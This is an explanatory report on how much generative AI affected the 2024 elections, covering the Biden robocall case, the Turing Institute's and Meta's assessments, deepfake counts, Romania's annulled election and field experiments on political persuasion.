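# How much AI affected the 2024 elections: the assessments made afterwards

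## What was feared in 2024, and what counts as an effect on an election

About 1.6 billion people, more than in any earlier year, voted in 74 national elections in 62 countries in 2024, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on elections. It was the first big election year since generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) had reached the public. Before the votes, many officials, researchers and journalists warned that AI-generated falsehoods could mislead voters on a large scale. Afterwards, the Alan Turing Institute in London, the social media company Meta and most journalists who looked back on the year judged the effect smaller than feared.

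Other totals for the year are higher because they count different things. The United Nations Development Programme counted 3.7 billion eligible voters, rather than ballots cast, in 72 countries, as Archis Mohan reported in the Business Standard. The Loop's *2024 elections* (2025) gives a total of 92 countries, including 21 that held only regional or local elections.

The technology had spread quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text, in November 2022. By April 2024, 23% of American adults had used such a chatbot, according to a national poll by Rainie and Husser (2024), *AI & Politics ‘24*. Tools for images and voices had become just as easy to use. In *AI is supercharging election disinformation worldwide*, Swenson and Chan (2024) reported for the Associated Press that making a convincing fake had once required a team with time, skill and money but now required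 only a typed prompt.

A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. A cheap fake misleads without AI, through cutting, slowing down or mislabelling real footage. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) gives the example of a crudely altered video that made Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, look drunk. Misinformation is false information, whatever the intent, and disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shape opinion, often run by or for a state. One example is Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated the websites of real newspapers. The US Justice Department seized 32 of its domains in September 2024.

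### The warnings

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024), published on 10 January, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk over the next two years. The Forum had surveyed more than 1,400 experts, policy-makers and industry leaders the previous September. A companion article from the World Economic Forum (2024) tied the new ranking to generative AI and noted that almost three billion people were due to take part in elections. The ranking reflects what these respondents worried about and contains no figure that a later election could prove wrong.

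Newspapers were blunter. Swenson and Chan's article of 14 March ran under a headline about AI "supercharging" election disinformation worldwide. Their main expert, the consultant Henry Ajder, said the question was no longer whether deepfakes could affect elections, but how influential they would be. In April the Washington Post ran a headline saying that deepfakes threatened to upend elections around the world and that nobody could stop them. Arick Wierson, a former adviser to Michael Bloomberg, went furthest and made a prediction that can be checked. He wrote in a Newsweek opinion piece (2024) that deepfakes "will alter, and in many cases change, the outcome" of elections across the globe.

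The public was worried too, though how worried depended on the question. In October 2023 AP-NORC (2023) asked Americans whether AI would increase or decrease the spread of false information in the coming presidential election, and 58% said it would increase it, as UChicago News reported in *Poll finds bipartisan concern about use of artificial intelligence in 2024 elections*. Someone could expect more false information without expecting it to change who won. Six months later Rainie and Husser asked 1,020 adults about the outcome itself, and 78% thought at least one of three abuses of AI was likely to affect it: manipulating social media, generating fake information, and persuading some voters to stay at home.

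*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 86% of the 1,345 AI researchers who responded thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. But the question covered the next thirty years and did not mention elections, so the result is weak evidence of what researchers expected in 2024.

Some warnings were more careful. The Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) urged British regulators to act before the July 2024 general election but also cautioned against fears that AI would directly change results, as Horton (2024) reported in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*. A few writers, including Mathew Ingram in CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024), suspected early on that the press was panicking about the technology.

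### The Biden robocall

An early case seemed to confirm these fears. On Sunday 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice first talked about Republican meddling and "a bunch of malarkey", a Biden catchphrase. It then asked them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

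Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any part in the scheme. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which sets out the US communications regulator's case against Kramer, reconstructs the weekend from emails and payment records. On Saturday morning Kramer sent the script to an acquaintance, the New Orleans street magician Paul Carpenter, who made two versions of the audio with ElevenLabs software and returned them the same morning. Kramer paid him $150. Carpenter said the job took under 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake Biden robocalls*. By 7:12 on Sunday evening a calling firm had placed 9,581 calls.

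Besides faking the voice, Kramer made the calls appear to come from the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Biden had stayed out of the primary because New Hampshire was voting earlier than the national party wanted. Kramer told investigators that he used a local number because people are more likely to answer one.

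On 8 February the FCC ruled that the limits in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices made by AI. The ruling applied an old restriction to a new technique, though news reports called it a ban on AI voices in robocalls. In September the agency fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which would have been a violation even if a human impressionist had read the script. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total for the gravity of the conduct. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls for the scheme, settled separately for $1 million.

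On 13 June 2025 a jury in Belknap County acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Kramer had never denied arranging the calls, and he testified that he meant them as a warning about AI. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned, and that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate because Biden had not declared himself one (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). Neither argument depended on how many people stayed at home. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the federal fine.

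However, Kramer lost a civil suit, *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), when the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire approved a magistrate judge's recommendation against him in November 2025. The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group and one of the plaintiffs, says the judgment covers all four of its claims, awards damages to three voters and permanently bars Kramer from such calls. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judgment was by default and the evidence was not tested at trial.

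### Four meanings of "effect"

It is hard to say whether the robocall affected the election, because the word "affect" is ambiguous. Most verdicts on the year have the same problem. When Asplund, Bicu and colleagues (2025) write in *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections* that AI proved "less disruptive to elections than feared", a reader has to ask what sort of disruption they mean. At least four things can be called an effect, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

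One is circulation, meaning how much AI content there was and how many people saw it. Platforms and fact-checkers can count this, at least for the content they catch. The count for the robocall is unusually good. 9,581 calls were placed, though some will have gone to voicemail that nobody played. That is a small share of a state's electorate. Far more people heard about the call through news stories that reported it as a fake, which is a different kind of exposure.

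Another kind of effect is persuasion, meaning a change in what people believe or how they vote (including whether they vote). View counts do not show whether this happened. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites research finding that fake news consumption was limited and concentrated in particular groups of users, which casts doubt on the idea that it widely sways elections. The robocall fooled at least one woman, who rang the number on her screen and explained that she had received a call from President Biden. That does not show that she or anyone else then skipped the primary, and the FCC did not need to find out. The law required it to show that Kramer intended to defraud, and an attempt with no victims would have been enough.

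Saying that AI changed a result is a much stronger claim than saying it persuaded voters, because enough votes must change in the right place to put a different candidate in office. The robocall did not change the result of the primary. Biden won on write-in votes, more than 50,000 ahead of Phillips, and would still have won easily if every one of the 9,581 calls had kept a Biden supporter at home.

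The last kind of effect is damage to trust in elections and information, or to the people a fake depicts or involves. This can happen without changing any votes, and even if the fake fools no one, since a voter who hears about enough fakes may start to doubt genuine recordings. After the robocall, the former party chair had to leave a restaurant dinner because strangers kept calling, and spent that night and all of the next day correcting the message. Three voters won damages in court. The robocall therefore did real harm, though it failed as election interference. People who cite it as proof that AI does or doesn't threaten elections are often talking about different kinds of effect.

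For all four, an effect of AI is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Kramer used AI to get a passable imitation of Biden's voice overnight for $150, but his phone list, spoofed number and timing did not depend on it.

### How small an effect could decide an election

Simple arithmetic links persuasion to election results, and it shows why "no evidence that AI changed votes" does not mean "AI changed no votes."

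Suppose a share *e* of voters sees a fake that hurts candidate A and helps candidate B. Of those who see it, a net share *s* switches from A to B. (Net, because a clumsy fake may drive some people the other way, and they have to be subtracted.) Out of *N* voters, A loses *e* × *s* × *N* votes and B gains the same number. Each switch therefore counts twice in the gap between them, and the margin, as a share of all votes, moves by about

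2 × *e* × *s*.

With invented numbers, if 10% of voters see the fake and a net 1% of them switch from A to B, one voter in a thousand has changed sides. The margin moves by 2 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. A fake that only keeps A's supporters at home, as the robocall was meant to do, moves the margin about half as far for each person it persuades, because B gains no votes.

An ordinary poll could not detect a shift of 0.2 points. Rainie and Husser's survey of 1,020 people had a margin of error of 3.2 points on a single percentage, and the error on the gap between two candidates is roughly twice that. To measure a lead to within 0.2 points, a pollster would need a random sample of about 960,000 voters. Even a sample that large would show only that the lead had moved, not whether the fake, a debate, a jobs report or the other side's advertising had moved it.

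A shift of 0.2 points, as in the illustration, could have reversed the 2024 result in California's 13th congressional district. Adam Gray beat John Duarte there by 187 votes out of about 211,000, or 0.09 points, and a 0.2-point shift would have been around 420 votes. The presidential result would have been harder to change. Kamala Harris's shortest route to winning was to carry Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania as well. Donald Trump won Wisconsin, the closest of the three, by 29,397 votes, or 0.86 points, about four times the shift in the illustration. He won Pennsylvania by 1.7 points. If 10% of voters there had seen a fake, it would have had to switch a net 8.5% of them from Trump to Harris to reverse the result.

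That is a lot for one piece of media to do, and there are reasons to think *s* is usually small. Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos told CJR that influence operations mostly flatter the views people already hold. Someone who was always going to vote for B can enjoy a fake about A, share it widely and add nothing to *s*. But averages can hide targeting. One of the experts whom Jackson and Conroy interviewed said that "a stadium full of people" would decide the American election. A campaign that reached those people could have a low *e* nationally and a high *e* among them.

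An estimate of votes moved needs both *e* and *s*, for the same content and the same voters. A platform's view counts provide some evidence about *e*. Researchers can learn something about *s* by showing volunteers a deepfake in a laboratory, but those volunteers had no choice about watching.

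## What the Turing Institute, Meta and other researchers counted

Most research on AI in the 2024 elections was about the number of fakes. Fewer researchers could say how many people saw them, and none measured how many votes the fakes changed.

### The Turing Institute's three reports

CETaS published reports in May, September and November 2024. Its researchers relied heavily on what others had already found. For the British general election, they "closely monitored open-source literature", according to *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, which Stockwell, the reports' lead author, submitted to a parliamentary committee in January 2025. The footnotes cite BBC, ABC and Channel 4 stories. The researchers were therefore unlikely to count a fake that no journalist or fact-checker had noticed.

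The May report identified AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections. King's College London's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes clear that the 112 included elections due later in 2024, so 17% is not the rate among elections already held. The report also counted an election with one fake audio clip the same as an election with fifty.

In September CETaS counted 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Counting only viral cases leaves out anything that circulated just in private groups or in one constituency. The Biden robocall might not have counted as viral before reporters picked it up.

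The November report covered the American campaign. CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation there, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. CETaS also commissioned an analysis of how three prominent deepfakes spread. One was a parody video of Kamala Harris. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans who had shared misleading content before, and none looked like a bot. The video's spread peaked after Elon Musk, who was publicly backing Trump, reposted it.

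Another showed a Secret Service agent apparently smiling during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Three of its ten most influential sharers were American news providers and a fourth was a fact-checking organisation. They reported that it was fake, but they also showed it to more people. Its total views would therefore include both people who were deceived and people who were reading a correction.

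CETaS concluded that such content had mostly reinforced what people already believed. That is plausible, but the tracking data cover the people who shared the deepfakes, and most people who see a post never share it. In a survey cited alongside the report, 48% of American respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, which suggests the deepfakes did more than reinforce beliefs. This evidence is also weak, because people are poor judges of what influenced them and may say "influenced" when a video only confirmed a choice they had already made.

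The wording of the verdict also varies more than most press coverage suggested:

- In May the researchers saw "limited evidence" that AI had stopped an expected winner from winning.
- In September Stockwell said "there remains no evidence AI has impacted the result of an election", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*.
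- In November there was a "lack of evidence" of any measurable impact on the American result, as DIGIT, a technology news site, put it.
- In January 2025 Stockwell told Parliament there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had "meaningfully impacted" results in 2024.

"No evidence" is the strongest of these, because it means the researchers found nothing pointing to an effect. "Lack of evidence" could mean none or too little, and "measurable" leaves open a shift too small to measure, such as 0.2 points. "No conclusive evidence" allows for suggestive evidence, and "meaningfully" allows for small effects. All four describe what researchers had found. The IET article goes further by opening with a claim about the elections themselves, that AI disinformation "did not meaningfully impact" the results. CETaS had no data on votes that could establish this.

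### Meta's figure of less than 1%

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it can see far more than any outside researcher. In December 2024 its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, published the company's conclusions in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, writing that the feared risks "did not materialize in a significant way". His main figure is that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. It covers the election periods in the United States, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, France, the UK, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil, plus the European Parliament vote.

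The figure counts fact-checkers' ratings, so it does not measure how many people saw the content. If fact-checkers rated 1,000 false posts and nine were made with AI, AI's share would be 0.9%. But if those nine had two million views each and the other 991 had 10,000 each, the AI posts would account for nearly two-thirds of the views. Their share of views could also be below 0.9%, if hardly anyone saw them. Meta could have settled this by publishing view counts, but its statement gives none for this content.

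As worded, the statement also compares AI content on political and social subjects with misinformation on every subject. If half of that misinformation was about other subjects, such as health cures and celebrities, AI's share of the political and social half would be twice the published share, which is still small, at under 2%.

Meta also refused 590,000 requests to its own image generator for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden, JD Vance and Tim Walz in the month before the American election, or about 20,000 a day. Many people evidently wanted such pictures, but not necessarily to deceive anyone, and one person who rephrased a request ten times could account for ten refusals. Anyone refused could also try another company's tool.

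On covert influence operations, Clegg wrote that the networks Meta investigated had made "only incremental" gains in productivity and content from generative AI. Meta removed about 20 new operations in 2024, and most of the networks it has disrupted struggled to find a real audience. A year later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, which investigates such campaigns. The two findings are compatible, since a campaign can publish far more without anyone reading it. But Meta was describing its own apps. Clegg wrote in the same statement that several operations had moved to platforms with fewer safeguards, and that fictitious Russia-linked videos about the American election had appeared on X and Telegram instead.

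Meta was also assessing its own work. In the statement, it credits its "existing policies and processes" with keeping the risk down, which no outsider can check without the underlying data. It also says that it removed too much harmless content. On 7 January 2025, about a month later, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on user-written notes. Meta therefore no longer collects the American ratings it would need to repeat the calculation for the 2026 midterms.

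### The 78 cases

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined what people had used AI for in the 2024 elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published that December, covers every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in those elections. Kapoor and Narayanan classified the cases themselves, and had earlier predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation.

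They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Of 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI, 19 seemed intended to improve campaign material, for example by translating a speech. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI clone of it to speak to voters. Venezuelan journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid reprisals from the government.

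Classifying AI content by intent is reasonable, but content can mislead people even when its maker didn't mean it to. Kapoor and Narayanan counted both parodies and chatbots' wrong answers to voters as non-deceptive, but a voter who acts on a wrong answer has still been misled. The Harris parody that CETaS tracked lost its label when Musk reposted it, so its maker's intent is not evidence of how Musk's followers understood it.

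For the deceptive half, the two estimated what each item would have cost to make without AI, by hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor. No item would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. Even at $500 each, all 39 would have cost less than $20,000, which is little for a national campaign or a state. The estimates show that these particular fakes did not need AI, but they are less informative about speed and volume, because a price per item leaves out the value of having fifty versions in several languages by the same evening.

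Kapoor and Narayanan also collected comparisons with cheap fakes. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the presidential election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1. According to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*, the News Literacy Project's catalogue had around 1,000 examples, 6% of which involved generative AI. If both figures describe the same list, about 60 items used AI, about 420 were cheap fakes, and the rest were other kinds of falsehood. VICE also says the 6% "didn't fool anybody", but the catalogue doesn't show who believed the fakes.

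These ratios are good evidence that AI was a minor source of the misinformation fact-checkers caught. They may understate AI's share of all misinformation, because fact-checkers can often expose a mislabelled photograph by finding the original, which they can't do for a wholly generated image.

The analysis carries a correction because its introduction first stated that most AI use was not deceptive, when 39 of 78 cases is exactly half. "Most" is accurate only if four cases of financial scams are excluded, which leaves 39 of 74, or 53%. The size of the database is a more serious problem. The analysis acknowledges that 78 cases worldwide could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that WIRED missed many. It cites a list of similar size from the German Marshall Fund, which has 133 entries since September 2023. But both lists depend on somebody noticing the fake, so they could easily share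 the same gaps.

### What larger searches found

Later research suggests that earlier counts missed many deepfakes. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, combined an existing database with fact-checks and news alerts to assemble 231 deepfakes about the American election alone, published between May and December 2024. Those published in the week before a major campaign event averaged 3.6 million views, and the others about 1.5 million. Averages like these depend heavily on a few very popular posts, but the deepfakes did have substantial audiences.

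What the deepfakes depicted matters as much as their number. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, examined a sample of 70 from the presidential election, taken from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which a laboratory at Purdue University maintains. They sorted them by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject:

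| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

Only the realistic attacks, 11.6% of a small sample (about eight items), match what most of the warnings described. Pictures that nobody was supposed to take literally were far more common, such as those using P'Nut, a squirrel that animal control had put down, to support Trump. The researchers also found that people using newer tools were no more likely to make realistic attacks than people using traditional editing. They don't conclude that the unrealistic pictures were harmless, because a joke can affect how people feel about a candidate without deceiving them.

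An attempt to count all AI-generated content gave a far larger number. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify about 2.5 million images from posts about the American election between July and September 2024. About 90% of the images got a usable result, and GPT-4o classified 12.3% of those, or roughly 275,000, as AI-generated. A different detector, used on the text, flagged only 1.4% of posts.

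GPT-4o, the detector, scored 0.96 out of 1 in a test on 2,400 images, half of them AI-generated. If it wrongly flags 4% of genuine images and misses 4% of generated ones, a flagged share of 12.3% implies a true share of about 9%, and more than a quarter of the flags are mistakes. The error could be larger on X, since the genuine test images came from a general web collection rather than from political posts. Even so, the true number of AI-generated images would be in the hundreds of thousands, counting repeats. Most would not belong on a list of election deepfakes, because GPT-4o was asked whether a machine had made the image, which would include things like a decorative picture of an eagle.

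The same difference in definitions explains most of the apparent conflict between CETaS's count and a survey by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) reports AI incidents in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive national elections, compared with CETaS's 19 elections out of 112. The IPIE counted any reported political use of generative AI over the whole year, including a party's own campaign material, while CETaS looked for interference and stopped in May. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents the IPIE counted.

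The survey contains 215 incidents, or about four per country. AI use turned up nearly everywhere, but the press reported few cases in any one country. The IPIE's press release stressed how widespread AI use was. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* stressed how few cases there were, with "just 215 instances", and wrongly described them all as deepfake disinformation.

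The IPIE counted 69% of incidents as having a harmful role. Its researchers built the database from media coverage, and IPIE (2025) explains that these incidents "were portrayed as" harmful. Journalists are more likely to report a smear than a translated leaflet, so the percentage partly reflects what makes news. The IPIE also acknowledges in its press release that it "remains difficult to measure the specific impact" of AI on particular elections.

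### Why nobody measured votes

Measuring how a fake affected votes requires knowing who saw it. The platforms hold that information and have been giving outsiders less of it. Chen and colleagues could check for automation only in X accounts created before May 2023, because their tool depended on a data service that the company shut down that year. Their dataset also ended on 30 September, five weeks before the election. Postiglione and colleagues had to leave 45 of their 231 deepfakes out of the engagement analysis because users or moderators had removed the posts or made them private. CETaS asked for laws requiring platforms to share data on harmful disinformation campaigns (Stockwell 2025, *Lessons Learned*).

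Platforms' own checks also miss things. Democracy Reporting International, a group that monitors elections, found 735 TikTok accounts impersonating parties or candidates across five elections in 2024 and 2025. TikTok removed 79% of them after the group reported them. Not all of these accounts necessarily used AI. Nobody knows how many fakes went undetected. Even *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026), which pooled two of the main tracking projects, could cover only the uses that came to public attention.

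Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to public information for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Only nine claimed to measure an impact. These were one-off experiments or surveys that tested whether people could recognise AI content, how confident they were that they could, or whether seeing it affected their memory, and none measured an effect on votes. The other 77 are mostly about what might happen, so their number doesn't indicate how much harm occurred.

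Lai and colleagues suggest measuring voter suppression first, because there is a definite act to look for. The New Hampshire robocall would have suited such a study, since the calls left phone records and the state records who votes. Comparing the 9,581 people who were called with the same number of similar people who were not could reliably detect a fall in turnout of about two percentage points, but would miss a much smaller one. The two groups might also differ in ways the researchers couldn't see. The effect of a video that spreads across several platforms over a month would be harder to measure, because there is no comparable record of who saw it.

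### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the hardest case for the reassuring assessments, because its Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election and mentioned AI in its reasons. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been in single digits in most polls and had declared no campaign spending, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents alleging a coordinated TikTok campaign for him, with about 25,000 accounts that became highly active two weeks before the vote and undisclosed payments to influencers. The documents compared the methods to Russian operations in neighbouring countries. The court annulled the election on 6 December, when Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off.

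The court cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but it identified no AI-generated video, image or text. The allegations were about accounts, money and TikTok's recommendation system, which uses machine learning to choose what people see but does not create the content. People often confuse recommending content with generating it. For example, panellists at an internet governance session summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #255 AI and disinformation* blamed the cancellation on foreign interference and "algorithmic manipulation", and also treated it as a warning about AI in elections.

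Who was behind the campaign is also disputed. The Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party. The party, a member of the governing coalition, said its campaign had been hijacked. The following month the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

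Romania's election therefore shows how narrow the finding is that AI-generated content had little visible effect in 2024, but doesn't refute it. CETaS published its last report of 2024 before Romania voted, Meta's list of elections left the country out, and the alleged campaign ran mainly on TikTok, which Meta doesn't own. Some AI-generated posts may well have circulated in Georgescu's favour, but neither the intelligence documents nor the court estimated how many votes the TikTok campaign changed, with or without AI.

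## The argument that the alarm was overblown

Chow (2024) wrote in TIME on 30 October, in *AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections*, that fears of AI derailing the American election "now appear to have been overblown". The vote was still six days away, so Chow could not yet rule out a "bombshell" fake released around election day, which Michigan Public (2024) recalled in a retrospective as the worst fear. On 19 December, Tuquero (2024) reported in *'Not the AI election'*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that the expected avalanche had never come. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that no massive last-minute campaign had misled voters about polling places.

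The two articles explain this differently. Chow cited research finding that political persuasion has very small effects and that voters dislike personally tailored messages, and noted that campaigns were slow to adopt the tools. Tuquero credited safeguards but emphasised that older methods worked well enough. Donald Trump, for example, repeated in speeches and interviews the false claim that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and it spread without AI. A Russian network produced a video in which a woman accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. Chow listed it among political deepfakes, but according to Tuquero it was staged footage made without AI.

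Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, focused more on campaigns' open use of AI. Narendra Modi in India and Eric Adams in New York used it to translate speeches. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, used a clone of his voice to give speeches from prison. In Tokyo's election for governor, Takahiro Anno, an obscure independent, had an AI avatar answer 8,600 questions from voters and came fifth out of 56 candidates. More routine uses included drafting fundraising emails. The Democratic National Committee told Chow that it also used AI to write code and to spot unusual removals from the voter rolls.

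Schneier and Sanders thought it unclear whether any of the fakes had a real effect. But they also wrote that Jason Palmer, a fringe candidate, beat Joe Biden in American Samoa's primary "at least partly" because of AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video. They offered no more evidence for that than anyone has that a fake changed votes, and it is just as hard to trace a result to a campaign's use of AI as to a deepfake.

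Other writers reached similar conclusions with varying confidence. The economist Sergei Guriev wrote that the worst predictions "were not borne out", in an article whose headline described deepfakes as not yet a problem (Guriev 2024). Motyl and Gurley observed in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* that many of the year's most influential images and clips showed real events. Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024) quoted one person who called AI "a red herring" and others who thought it was too soon to tell.

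The agreement among these retrospectives is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources. Chow and Tuquero both interviewed Schiff and a colleague, and relied on the same American intelligence assessment and on Meta's statements. Tuquero also interviewed Schneier. Chow included a dissenter, Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University, who warned that nobody could see what was circulating on WhatsApp.

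### Three premises

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025), gives the fullest version of the argument. It grew out of a 2024 MIT Technology Review article, *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*. Simon and Altay were sceptics before the results came in and their prediction held up, but they also had a published position to defend. They limit their claims to broadly democratic countries.

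They argue that a flood of AI-made falsehoods would matter only if AI added more falsehoods than reliable information, and if those falsehoods reached people and persuaded them.

Simon and Altay largely accept the first premise. Nobody can measure how much AI helps honest writers compared with liars, so they assume for the sake of argument that people use it only to mislead. They also suggest that liars may gain more, because a newspaper caught publishing a fabricated image loses readers' trust, while an anonymous account has little to lose.

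Simon and Altay call the second premise "the main bottleneck". AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, but they still have to get the attention of voters who are already swamped with content. Advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta during the American presidential race alone. The best evidence they cite comes from India, where researchers examined two million WhatsApp messages. Of the 1,858 that went viral, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content. This partly answers Hoffmann's worry, because fact-checkers normally can't see messages on a private network like WhatsApp, but the study didn't cover groups in American swing states.

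Some fakes did reach large audiences, however, including the Harris parody that Elon Musk reposted. The second premise is therefore false for any fake that a famous person shares. Simon and Altay could fairly reply that the parody spread because of Musk's following, and that a crudely edited video would have reached as many people.

They argue that people judge a recording more by who shares it than by how real it looks, so a shaky phone video from the BBC will convince more people than a flawless clip from a stranger. They also cite a review of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, in which people were generally good at recognising false news and erred towards doubting true news. Judging a news story is a different task, though, from recognising a cloned voice on the telephone. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs yet barely change how people feel about a candidate,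 so a fake may likewise change what people believe without changing how they vote.

### What field experiments on advertising found

The evidence for that third premise comes mostly from field experiments, in which researchers pick voters at random to receive a real campaign's messages and compare them with voters who receive none. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments from American general elections and found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. They then ran nine more and again found an average effect of zero. They found persuasion in only two rare situations. One was when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The other was when a campaign contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the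 effect immediately, but this effect faded.

A few leaflets or ads may be too little advertising to have much effect. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger campaign. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning American organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Trump and for Biden in five closely fought states. The study compared 1,711,547 people assigned to see the ads with 287,735 assigned not to see them. On average, the ads changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −0.30 to +0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

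Simon and Altay describe this as 1.7 million voters seeing an average of 754 ads each and hardly changing. That overstates the trial in two ways. Facebook could match only about 60% of the group to accounts, and the 754 figure is the average for those matched, so roughly a million voters saw that many ads on average. The estimates also cover everyone assigned to see the ads, including people the ads never reached, so the effect on those who did see them could have been up to two-thirds larger. More importantly, Aggarwal and colleagues measured only whether people voted, and they state that they could not assess whom people voted for.

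A smaller experiment did measure votes. In *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly chose Florida ZIP codes to receive pro-Democratic ads on Facebook and Instagram before the 2018 midterms. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, and the estimated effects on the Democratic vote share were very small.

This is better evidence than anything collected about deepfakes in 2024, because it comes from real elections with a proper comparison group. But it only covers ads, which openly take a side and mostly repeat things voters have heard. A convincing fake recording of a candidate admitting to fraud would tell voters something new, and Aggarwal and colleagues note that persuasion is most effective when it gives new information to poorly informed people. For ethical reasons, nobody has run a field experiment with a fake scandal.

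### The argument from demand

Simon and Altay also argue, as Kapoor and Narayanan did alongside their analysis of 78 cases, that people look for stories that fit what they already think. A voter who is sure that the other party cheats will find a false story about cheating with or without AI, because the internet has plenty. More false stories matter only if people wanted more than they could already find, and Simon and Altay see no sign that they did. The additional fakes compete for the attention of the same small group of heavy consumers.

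This explains why crude fakes were good enough in 2024, since people don't inspect a video closely when they like its message. It also fits the order of events in the Springfield, Ohio, case. Trump and JD Vance claimed that Haitian immigrants there were eating pets, and AI-generated pictures of the animals followed. Simon and Altay apply the same reasoning to Slovakia, where a fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing election fraud went viral two days before the 2023 vote, which the pro-Russian side won. They attribute both the result and the recording's popularity largely to existing distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the recording changed no votes.

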